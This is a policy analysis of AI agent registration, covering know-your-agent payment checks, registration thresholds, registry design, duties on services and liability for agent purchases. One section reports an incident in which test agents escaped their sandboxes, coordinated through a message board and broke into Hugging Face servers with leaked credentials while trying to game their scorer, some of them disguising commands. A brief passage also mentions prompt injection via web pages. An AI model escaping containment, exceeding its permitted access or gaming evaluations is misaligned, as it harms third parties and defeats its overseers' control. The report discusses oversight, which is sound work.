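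The companies mostly publish figures on their reach. Ant told PYMNTS that its wallet network covers 1.8 billion accounts and 150 million merchants (*Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*), and Visa cites more than 175 million merchant locations. These figures do not include how many agents have enrolled or how many purchases they make. Visa declined to tell VentureBeat in October 2025 how many agents it had approved, and none of the networks seems to have published a count since.

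Estimates of agents' purchases also come from companies that sell identity services. The chief executive of one, Socure, wrote that agents had driven over $22 billion in global online sales by Black Friday 2025, according to PYMNTS. That total may include sales where a person bought a product that an AI system recommended. VentureBeat noted that much of the AI traffic to shops consisted of agents browsing and researching, which gives merchants less reason to install a check designed for payments.

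### Do the checks cut fraud?

There appears to be no independent measurement of whether know-your-agent checks reduce fraud, and the sellers' own figures do not measure it either. Visa says it prevented $40 billion of fraud in the year to September 2023, two years before it launched the protocol. *From bot to buyer*, by Visa's chief product officer (Forestell, 2025), reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% over six months, and 40% in the United States. If these figures are right, merchants have a problem, but the figures do not measure how much of it the protocol solves.

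The checks should work well against bots that criminals use to test thousands of card numbers until one works, because those bots would not be on Visa's list. The checks should do less against a thief who enrols someone else's card with a legitimate assistant. The assistant would pass every check at the shop, and the only defence would be the step where the cardholder approves the assistant. If agents become common, fraud will probably move towards that step, so the quality of a bank's or wallet's approval process may matter more than the registry.

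Even good data on disputes would be hard to interpret. Honest operators have the most reason to enrol early, so approved agents could have lower fraud rates than unapproved ones even if the vetting achieved nothing. Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants, as seems to have happened with the website certifier TRUSTe. A payment company could test whether the check works by applying it to a random half of agent traffic at a group of shops, then comparing chargebacks and wrongly refused purchases between the halves. The networks have the data and the position to run such a trial, and a clear result would help them sell the service.

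Brodsky expects that building KYA into payment and fraud systems would reduce wrongly declined purchases "without compromising security". This is a forecast, and his company sells payment software. He also expects that agents will need prior human approval for their payments until such systems are widespread. That seems more likely to prove right, and both current pilots are consistent with it.

### Who decides which agents may trade

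The main objection to the network schemes is that a private company decides who gets on the list. VentureBeat warned that Visa's process could favour large technology firms over start-ups, or that Visa could come under pressure to block competitors' agents or politically controversial ones. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe were already investigating Visa when it launched the protocol. The Stack's *Visa, Mastercard, Ant Group band together for agentic commerce framework* puts the three companies' combined annual revenue at more than $77 billion, which makes it hard for a small operator to challenge them. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in payments between businesses is moving to whoever determines what the software may do.

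Mastercard's documentation, as quoted by PPC Land, requires registration to transact as an agent on its network. Fourez advertises that merchants can admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic", so if a network rejects a start-up, the start-up's agent might be unable even to look at prices, let alone pay.

The networks reply that their systems are open. Forestell writes that Visa built its protocol on existing web technology, that the protocol can coexist with those of AI companies, and that merchants cannot practically build a separate connection for every AI platform. Rubail Birwadker, also of Visa, warned that without common standards commerce could split into closed systems. This is a fair point, since a shop that could sell only to one AI company's agents would be no better off.

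Ant International (2026) announced in September that it, Mastercard and Visa would work towards shared principles for tracing each agent to a validated operator or owner, certifying it against security and behavioural requirements, and monitoring its transactions continuously. An operator might then have to prove its identity once instead of three times, though each network still does its own verification and makes its own decisions. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has also published a draft framework for agent payments and says later publications may add KYA and a marker identifying agent transactions (EMVCo).

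Openness in this sense lets anybody read the specification and connect to it, but it does not give a rejected operator a reason for the refusal or anyone to complain to. Warner's bill would at least let a registered operator appeal to a public agency when a large platform shuts it out. The networks could voluntarily offer something similar by publishing their criteria, the number of applications they reject and a route for appeals, none of which would help criminals much. In their defence, shops that rely on a list need somebody to keep it, and a network that admitted bad agents would lose its merchants' confidence. An operator that Visa turns away can try Mastercard or a bank transfer, at least while the networks decide separately. Closer cooperation between them would save honest operators work, but it could mean that one rejection counts everywhere.

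### What financial regulators have said

Regulators said little about agent identity in 2025. In August, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller described agentic AI as apparently the next wave in payments and still in its early days (Auto Remarketing, *Fed's Waller highlights why, 'It is an exciting time'*). In October, the Federal Reserve held a payments conference where a panel from the companies building these systems discussed how to complete the "trust chain" between users and merchants (Federal Reserve).

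In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund published a note calling on regulators to require know-your-agent checks. PYMNTS reports that the note also recommends tokens and signed mandates that limit what an agent can do, which are close to what payment networks sell. The IMF can only advise, and no regulator seems to have adopted the requirement.

Waller was more specific in September 2026 than he had been a year earlier, naming authentication, liability and fraud as the main obstacles to trust, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). Authentication used to mean proving that the buyer was authorised to pay, and now it must also show that an agent has authority to pay for the buyer. Waller noted that card networks were already developing ways to register agents and record customers' approvals. He announced no rules,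 but asked whether the market would settle on platform-specific standards or ones that work across platforms, and thought the latter could help smaller merchants and payment providers compete.

According to Loosemore, Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, has asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to identify wider side effects before private standards become established. If a regulator waits until every shop has connected to one network's registry, it will find it hard to ask for another arrangement.

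Singapore's regulator has worked most closely with the industry. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework it developed with banks and financial technology companies. It covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records the firm keeps in case something goes wrong. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions the framework is meant for. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so banks don't have to follow it. Ant, Mastercard and Visa are still building on it, and will work together in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, a platform that the MAS convenes.

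## Which agents would have to register, and what the record would say

Registration rules differ widely in which agents they cover. Mastercard registers agents that seek to make payments through its network, the European Union will register AI systems based on the use their providers sell them for, and Estonia plans to register whichever agent a person chooses. A registration threshold can cover every agent, or only agents with a powerful underlying model, a sensitive field or type of action, many users, or a request for access to somebody else's service. Ideally, operators could tell beforehand whether the threshold applied to them, could not easily evade it, and would not have to register harmless agents, but none of these five thresholds meets all three criteria.

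### Every agent

A rule that covers every agent requires no measurements, but it does require a definition of "agent", and agency is a matter of degree. A mail program is probably an agent if it decides which messages to answer, and probably not if it files messages by fixed rules. An operator whose product is near the boundary could call it a chatbot or ordinary automation to avoid registering.

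A universal registration rule would also cover a student whose assistant sorts her lecture notes. Chan and colleagues doubt that universal ID requirements are warranted, given the burdens, the risks and the uncertainty about wider effects. The main argument for universal registration is that a service could treat any agent without an entry as suspicious, much as police treat a car without plates. That would be fair only if registering took a few minutes.

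### The model's capability or training compute

A more capable model can do more harm, so a registration threshold could depend on the model inside the agent. The EU's AI Act has the best-known threshold of this kind, although it puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models and does not register agents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses "systemic risk" if technical evaluation finds high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

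Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because they have to book the chips. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include one method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture, which uses the model's size and the amount of training data. In the hardware method, for example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would together complete 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days.

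Outsiders have to estimate which models are above the line, so a regulator would need the developers' own records. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 33 published models, most of them released before mid-2025, were above it, and could not rule out 22 more. Where developers disclosed too little, it inferred training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the line, when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it.

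The threshold also goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon cross it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising it to 10²⁶ would probably help only temporarily, since Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

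A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, or by reusing parts of existing models or expanding one. It can also make up for less training by using more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it reason longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing power when it runs. Tools and memory can also turn a modest model into a powerful agent. The operator or user often makes these choices, so nobody can measure them when the developer finishes training.

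Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but inadequate on their own. They seem even weaker for registering agents. Many popular assistants run on leading models, so a program that only drafts emails could have to register while a fraudster's agent on a smaller model would not. Testing capability directly would be better, but the result depends on the tools, time and safeguards the agent has during the test.

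### The field or the type of action

The EU's high-risk list and China's plan for sensitive sectors both depend on the field an agent works in. An operator can apply such a rule before launch if its product has one purpose, such as scoring loan applications. The rule works poorly for general assistants, which operators can market simply for office work. It can also cover tools that do little harm. For example, the maker of a program that reminds a bank's loan officers of missing documents might have to claim an exception because the program works in a sensitive field.

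The type of action is easier to observe. Chan and colleagues would concentrate on services through which agents make large payments or contact people. A bank can see a payment and a telephone company can see a call, whatever the operator's sales material claims. Operators usually know beforehand whether their agent can pay or telephone, though not how often it will. But if registration were required only for payments of €1,000 or more, an operator could avoid it by having the agent send €9,000 as ten payments of €900. Requiring registration for any payment would cover an assistant that buys bus tickets, and requiring it for any telephone call would cover one that books a table at a restaurant.

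### The number of users

China requires a security assessment of a companion service once it has a million registered users. A similar threshold for registering agents would spare small firms and cover the products whose faults affect the most people. Nobody knows an agent's user count before launch, so the duty to register would have to begin when the operator reaches the threshold.

An operator could stay below a million users by selling the same assistant under three brands with 900,000 users each, unless the regulator added them together. Software that people download and run themselves may have no user count. The number of users is also a poor measure of harm to outsiders, because a fraudster with one account can have an agent telephone 100,000 pensioners without reaching the threshold, while a recipe assistant with two million users would have to register.

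The 50 million threshold in Senator Warner's bill is different because it applies to the number of customers the platform has. An agent with a single user could still need to register before using that platform's interface.

### A request for access

Under Warner's bill and the card networks' schemes, operators register because they want access to a service. Registering requires no forecast, because the operator knows when it wants access and the service can check for an entry at that moment.

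Operators can avoid registration by having the agent use the customer's own browser or by choosing services that don't ask for it, and criminals can break in. The threshold also needlessly covers hobbyists, such as someone whose own software reorders coffee filters, and the burden on them depends almost entirely on the length of the form. It still seems the best starting point for agents that shop, book or pay, because operators who evade it usually lose the access that made registration worthwhile. It does little to protect people whom agents contact directly, and a threshold based on phone calls or messages would suit them better.

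### Four agents compared

The comparison below uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's high-risk list, a threshold of one million users and an access rule like Warner's. These choices are illustrative, and no existing law combines them.

| Agent | Every agent | Model's training compute | Field or type of action | Number of users | Request for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's self-hosted assistant | Yes | Depends on the model she downloads | No, unless payments count | No, one user | Yes for a large platform's interface; no if it uses her browser |
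| Travel agent with three million users | Yes | Probably, if it runs on a leading model | No under the EU list; yes if payments count | Yes | Yes on large platforms |
| Bank's lending agent | Yes | No for a small scoring model; probably for a leading general one | Yes, credit scoring | No, if the bank has 400,000 borrowers | Rarely, since it works inside the bank |
| Laboratory's test agents | Only if the rule covers unreleased agents | Probably above the line, but the EU exempts research before release | No | No users | No request |

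The travel agent meets the most thresholds, although its operator is already easy to find because it is a company with an address and a brand.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. A hobbyist with enough hardware could therefore run a model close to the frontier and still have only one user. Registering all such people to find a few dangerous ones would not be worthwhile. Requiring registration only when their agents make payments or phone strangers would affect far fewer of them.

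The lending agent meets the field threshold because it can help refuse someone a mortgage. It would fall outside Warner's bill, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as focused on agents for consumers to use for shopping and similar activities. EU banks welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

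### The Hugging Face incident

The laboratory's test agents have a real counterpart. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). It launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

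According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could install software through an internal package server, and they exploited flaws in that server to leave each other notes and reach the internet. On 10 July one agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed online. Over the next few days agents used credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They were trying to pass their test. OpenAI thinks a primary driver was looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked.

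Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that carried out thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model powered the agents or who ran them, and it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company, nine days after the agents first compromised its production systems.

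OpenAI describes the model behind most of the activity as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype had no customers, so a threshold based on users would not have covered it. Testing cyber skills is not on the EU's high-risk list. The agents used other people's credentials instead of asking anyone for access.

The training threshold would have missed them because of how the EU defines a general-purpose model. OpenAI says the prototype was comparable in scale to its model GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training compute was very probably above 10²⁵ operations. But the EU's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act also exempts testing before release. The Act makes no general distinction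 between internal and external systems, so it could cover an agent that a laboratory's staff use for daily work, but normally not one that exists only for tests.

Only two of the thresholds could have covered the prototype: a rule for every agent, including those being tested, or a capability threshold that applied as soon as training ended. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, but without the safeguards of OpenAI's products, so a registry entry for the product would have described a different system. Training compute would also have been an incomplete measure of the danger, because OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used extremely high reasoning effort.

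Even a complete entry might not have helped Hugging Face. It would presumably have described the test agents as isolated, but OpenAI's timeline shows that an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity, but the people leading the response in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face could not have matched the traffic to an entry, because the agents were using the credentials of Hugging Face users. The agents had also gained a foothold in an application on another cloud platform, so a published list of OpenAI's network addresses might not have identified the traffic. An ID carried by the agents would have been weak evidence too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

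A public register is therefore a poor tool for test agents. It would be better for laboratories to notify a regulator confidentially before they test a highly capable model with its safeguards off, and to name someone who can stop the test at any hour. Police investigating the attack would then at least have had a short list of laboratories to call. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require testing before release, which might not cover a model that nobody plans to release, but Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill would also create a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

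### A sample record

The schemes also differ in what they record. For example, the EU's entries identify a company, while Drake's would identify an agent by its key. The illustrative record below, for the flight-booking assistant, combines the useful parts.

| Field | Example | Who vouches for it | Who can see it | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Travel company's legal name, company number and address for legal papers | The registry, using the company register | Everyone | Still valid |
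| Emergency contact | A desk that can stop the assistant at any hour | The registry, after a test call | Services and authorities | Still valid |
| Product and purpose | Books flights and hotels for consumers | The operator | Everyone | Usually valid |
| Model | Name, version and date of the last change | The model's developer | Everyone | Out of date at once |
| Tools and powers | Can search, email and pay by card; cannot telephone | The operator, with an auditor for payments | Everyone | Needs checking |
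| Test results | Wrong bookings per 1,000; resistance to planted instructions | An independent tester | Summary for everyone, details for authorities | Out of date at once |
| Incidents | Confirmed cases, listed by version | The registry, from services' reports | Totals for everyone | True of the old version only |
| Verification key | The key that services use to check the assistant's signature | The registry, once the operator proves it holds the matching secret key | Everyone | Still valid |
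| Status | Active, suspended or withdrawn | The registry | Everyone | Still valid unless the registry requires a review |

The product's purpose is the only item the operator vouches for alone. The operator knows the purpose best, and a false statement would be fairly easy to expose by using the product. An outsider has to vouch for test results because the operator benefits from good ones.

The record omits the traveller's name, which the operator holds, and her €200 limit, which belongs in the assistant's credential. It is harder to decide where the operator's hidden instructions to the assistant belong. They might show that somebody has told the assistant to ignore safety rules, but Chan and colleagues point out that they can also contain sensitive information about users. An auditor could read the instructions and record only whether there was a problem.

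Model updates make the record unreliable on the points a cautious airline would most want to check. A new model can fail in different ways, so last month's error rate might be far too low or too high. If the travel company uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer may replace it with a newer version without the company knowing. This is why the developer would vouch for the field that identifies the model. It could notify the registry once, and the registry could mark the entry of every assistant built on that model.

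Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular job, raises the same problem. Chan and colleagues propose giving the fine-tuned system its own identifier, linked to the original's. In the sample record, a new identifier would leave the test field empty until somebody repeated the tests. An empty field is less misleading than an old result, and operators would have a reason to fill it if services gave more freedom to recently tested agents. Without such a reason, entries would probably go out of date, as they seem to in China's filing system.

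Incidents and test results are also easy to misread. Suppose an assistant with three million users has 300 confirmed complaints, and another with 300 users has three. Public totals would make the first look worse, though its complaint rate is a hundred times lower (one per 10,000 users rather than one per 100), so the record should show rates. Chan and colleagues suggest that incidents could be grouped more finely, for example all those involving hospitals and one version of a model. They also caution that it can be hard to tell whether test results hold outside the test.

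### How many entries

The sample record describes a product. A registry of running instances would be a very different undertaking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assistant has ten million users who each start five sessions a day, and that every session is a new instance:

10,000,000 users × 5 sessions = 50,000,000 instance entries a day

Registering every session would create about 18 billion entries a year for one assistant. If each session started three sub-agents that also needed entries, the daily total would rise from 50 million to 200 million. A registry of operators would need only one entry for the assistant's operator, and a product registry would add perhaps twelve entries a year if the operator changed the model every month. A registry of links between users and agents would hold ten million entries and would also be a list of customers.

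Computers could easily store these entries, but people could not check them all. At one kilobyte each, 50 million entries take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Checking one day's entries at a minute each would take more than 830,000 hours, or about 104,000 officials working eight-hour days. The Dutch government's register, which people fill in by hand, held 1,450 entries in June 2026, fewer than the number of sessions this assistant would produce in three seconds.

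Airlines and investigators still need to be able to trace the session that bought forty seats. With the two-part identifier that Chan and colleagues propose, only the system code needs an entry in a public registry. The airline could look up that code to find the travel company, then quote the instance code in its complaint. The travel company could use the instance code to find the session in its own records, which it would have to keep for a fixed period, as banks do. At 50 million sessions a day, 90 days of records would be 4.5 billion entries, but the public registry would still hold only one entry for the operator and one for each version of the product.

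## What services would have to check, and who pays when an agent does harm

The main objection to registering agents is that even a complete and current registry holds only agents whose operators chose to register, and people planning fraud have little reason to do so. The usual reply is that services can turn unregistered agents away. If no bank, shop or airline will deal with a thief's unregistered agent, it can't buy anything or move money.

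Refusing unregistered agents works only if enough services do it, and the number needed depends on what the agent is being used for. An agent can empty a stranger's loyalty account only through the airline that runs the account, so that airline can protect its customers even if no other service checks. But a stolen card works almost anywhere. If 95 out of 100 shops refuse unregistered agents, the thief will use one of the other five, and the cardholder is no better off. To stop this kind of fraud, the check has to happen at a point every purchase passes through, such as the card network or the cardholder's bank.

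Refusals also don't stop an agent that phones a pensioner or breaks in with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face. A fraudster can register under the name of a front company, so the check is reliable only if the entry identifies who really runs the agent.

### Four strengths of duty

A law can let a service refuse unregistered agents, which most private businesses can already do. It can require the service to accept registered agents, or to check every agent. It can also let the service choose whether to check, and protect it from liability if it does. Lawmakers can combine these rules, which appear very unevenly across the eight cases.

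| Case | Rule for services | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs in research | May refuse | Chan and colleagues would restrict agents without IDs only in limited experiments, but suggest that banks might have to obtain IDs for large transactions |
| Company-law proposals | Must check, in Hadfield's version | Werbach relies on incentives, and his protection from liability goes to operators |
| EU database | May refuse | Nobody has to look up an entry |
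| Government algorithm registers | May refuse | They inform citizens and auditors, and services have no role |
| China | May refuse | App stores must check companion services, but the agent policy puts no such duty on shops or banks |
| AI AGENT Act | Large platforms must accept registered agents | They may refuse unregistered ones but don't have to |
| Estonia's agent code | No duty reported | Authorities could look up a code |
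| Commercial checks | May refuse | Contracts with the card networks set the terms |

None of the eight clearly protects a service that checks, which is a little surprising because card payments already offer this kind of protection. In October 2015 the American card networks changed their rules so that the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops fell on whichever side, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chip cards. No law required shops to buy chip readers, but most bought them within a few years. Counterfeit fraud fell, and criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip made no difference.

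If services are protected from liability once they have done the required check, they may stop looking for other problems. An airline that checked an agent's entry and then sold it forty seats without questioning the order should still be liable for the loss. It would make more sense to limit the protection to what the check can establish, such as who runs the agent and what the user allowed.

### Amazon and Perplexity

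Because services can refuse agents, some operators have a reason to hide them. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a label telling websites that an agent was at work. Amazon could have used the label to block the assistant.

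Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the assistant out of the store until trial, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted it on 4 August.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The Act applies to "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so it was the user who accessed the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

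McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the ruling important but narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, and it left open a different result if Perplexity turned out to have more control. Eric Goldman, in comments below the post, asks where this leaves users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon's store, Amazon might have a claim against them, and a footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

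On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That is the latest ruling, and the case has gone back to the district court. Amazon has since turned from hacking law to contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and told customers that unauthorised agents violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

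Amazon argues that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But an agent that operates openly is much easier to turn away, and Amazon has its own agents to promote. Perplexity would have gained nothing by labelling its assistant. A registry alone would not have changed this, because Amazon already knew who ran Comet and Muse and objected to letting them in.

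A duty to accept registered agents rewards operators for being open. Warner's draft U.S. Senate bill would require Amazon to admit Perplexity's assistant once Perplexity had registered and met Amazon's published security standards. It would also forbid interface changes meant to undermine agents' access. These requirements seem justified for a shop with more than 50 million customers, but they would be excessive for a small hotel, whose refusal does a customer little harm.

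### What know-your-customer law has achieved

The closest tested model for requiring services to check agents is know-your-customer law. Before an American bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number. It must also verify the customer's identity, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The identification rule covers accounts but not one-off services such as cashing a cheque. A similar rule for agents would require a bank to check a customer's AI assistant when she links it to her account, but an airline that sells one ticket to a stranger's assistant might not have to check anything.

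The cost of checks falls hardest on small firms. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 11 banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. A small shop that had to check agents would face the same disadvantage unless a payment company ran the checks for it.

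Evidence on how much crime these rules stop is mixed, and much of it is discouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent thousands of emails to company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identity document. Anyone who can buy a company this way could register an agent in its name, and a service that looked up the entry would see a genuine company.

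Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. This probably understates the benefit, because recovered money doesn't reflect crimes that people gave up or never tried. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found in *Drug Money and Bank Lending* that after Colombia tightened its rules, deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking. The checks evidently made banks less useful to traffickers, though the study does not show that trafficking fell. This suggests that a strict check on agents at a bottleneck can push criminals out of it, even if few are caught.

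The worst side effect is that banks drop whole groups of customers. A bank earns little from a small money-transfer business and risks a very large fine if the business launders money, so closing the account is the safe choice even if the owner is honest. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks along the Mexican border had closed accounts over a three-year period for reasons related to the money-laundering rules.

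Services that had to check agents, and paid fines for mistakes, would have the same incentive. A shop could admit assistants from four or five well-known companies and refuse all others, and it would lose little business by turning away a hobbyist who runs her own software. One remedy is to require services to accept agents that pass the check. In banking, EU law already gives people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account, although banks must still verify who they are.

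### When a shop would check without being told to

A law is unnecessary where services gain from checking anyway. Suppose a shop buys a suitcase for €170 and sells it for €190, so an honest order earns €20. A fraudulent order costs €200, which is the lost suitcase plus a €30 fee when the cardholder's bank reverses the payment. Looking up an agent costs 5 cents and would stop 60% of fraudulent orders. It would also turn away honest agents whose operators haven't registered. If *p* is the share of agents' orders that are fraudulent, and *u* the share of honest agents with no entry, checking pays when

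*p* × 60% × €200 > €0.05 + (1 − *p*) × *u* × €20

The left side is the fraud the shop avoids on an average order, and the right side is the fee plus the profit it loses on honest customers.

| Situation | Checking pays if fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2% of honest agents have no entry | 0.4% of orders (1 in 270) |
| 50% have no entry, and the shop refuses them | 7.7% (1 in 13) |
| 50% have no entry, and the card network covers any fraud that passes the check | 4.8% (1 in 21) |
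| 50% have no entry, and the shop asks their users to confirm the order, losing one honest sale in ten | 0.9% (1 in 115) |

All these figures are invented for illustration, and the last row assumes that asking for confirmation stops as much fraud as refusing would. Card fraud in general is well below 1% of spending. Unless agents attract far more fraud than that, a shop has no reason to refuse unregistered agents while half of the honest ones are unregistered. As long as shops don't refuse them, their operators have no reason to register. Asking for confirmation is the most promising solution, because it costs the shop little and still gives operators a reason to register.

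For a telephone company that loses nothing when an agent deceives a pensioner, the left side is zero, so checking never pays.

### Is the user bound by what her agent buys?

American contract law covered purchases made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. This definition covers a vending machine's software as well as an AI assistant, and it does not require registration. Electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. A federal law of 2000, the E-SIGN Act, also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it binds.

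The uniform Act lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if she had no chance to correct it and acts promptly. A customer who types 40 instead of 4 on a website may therefore be able to cancel the order. If her own AI agent makes the same mistake, the rule probably doesn't help her, because it refers to an error by an individual.

The EU has no general statute on electronic agents, so each country's contract law decides whether a contract made by an agent binds its user. Consumers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms for fixed dates, which are among the things people are most likely to ask an agent to buy.

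A model law on automated contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 for countries to copy, contains an optional rule that fits agents better. It would stop a business from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the business knew this or should have known. A check would matter a great deal under this rule because it could show the business what the user expected. An airline that had read a credential for a single seat under €200 would find it hard to deny knowing that a more expensive booking was unexpected, while an airline that saw only a browser would not have that information.

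### Is the payment unauthorised?

A user who is bound by the contract might still try to recover the money through her bank. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, meaning use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which she gets no benefit. For debit cards and bank transfers, the limit is $50 if she reports the loss within two business days of discovering it, and it rises after that. But if she gave someone the means to pay, whatever that person does with it counts as authorised until she tells the bank to stop. A user who gives her assistant a card number or a login is probably in that position.

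Both rules describe payments by a *person* other than the customer. The Ninth Circuit held only that an assistant is a tool under hacking law, but a bank could argue by analogy that a payment made through a tool is the customer's own. That would be especially harsh on a user whose assistant obeyed instructions hidden in a malicious web page. She could answer that the attacker was the person who started the payment. No court seems to have settled the point.

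Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment, normally by the end of the next business day, and cannot prove authorisation merely by showing that somebody used the customer's card or login. A customer can also ask, within eight weeks, for a refund of a card payment she authorised without knowing the exact amount, if the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected given her past spending. Legislators had car rentals and hotel minibars in mind, but giving an AI agent an open-ended instruction looks quite similar.

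Registration alone wouldn't change any of these rules, but a recorded limit would, because it gives the bank and the seller evidence of what the user allowed.

### A good hotel in New York

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells her agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. Suppose she expected to pay about $250 a night, and the agent books two non-refundable nights at $1,400 each. She owes $2,800 instead of about $500, so about $2,300 is in dispute.

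Nobody hacked the agent, and it presumably met her request for a good room by booking one at $1,400. Under American law the contract probably stands, because the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake, and her bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. In the EU she might get a refund under the rule on unexpected amounts if she never approved the total. If she had approved the $2,800 on her phone when her bank asked, she would have little basis for a complaint.

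| What the hotel could see | Who probably bears the $2,300 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary browser and a saved card | The user, unless she can recover it from the agent's operator |
| A registered agent with no spending limit | The user, though she and the hotel can both identify the operator |
| A registered agent with a limit of $300 a night, which the hotel checks | Nobody, because the hotel refuses the booking |
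| The same agent and limit, but the hotel doesn't check | Unclear; the hotel, if the law obliged it to check |

The registry entry helps the user find the operator, but that makes little difference here because she chose the agent and usually knows who runs it. The outcome depends on her price limit, which exists only if somebody asked her for one. An assistant that asks "up to how much a night?" would prevent more of these disputes than any registry.

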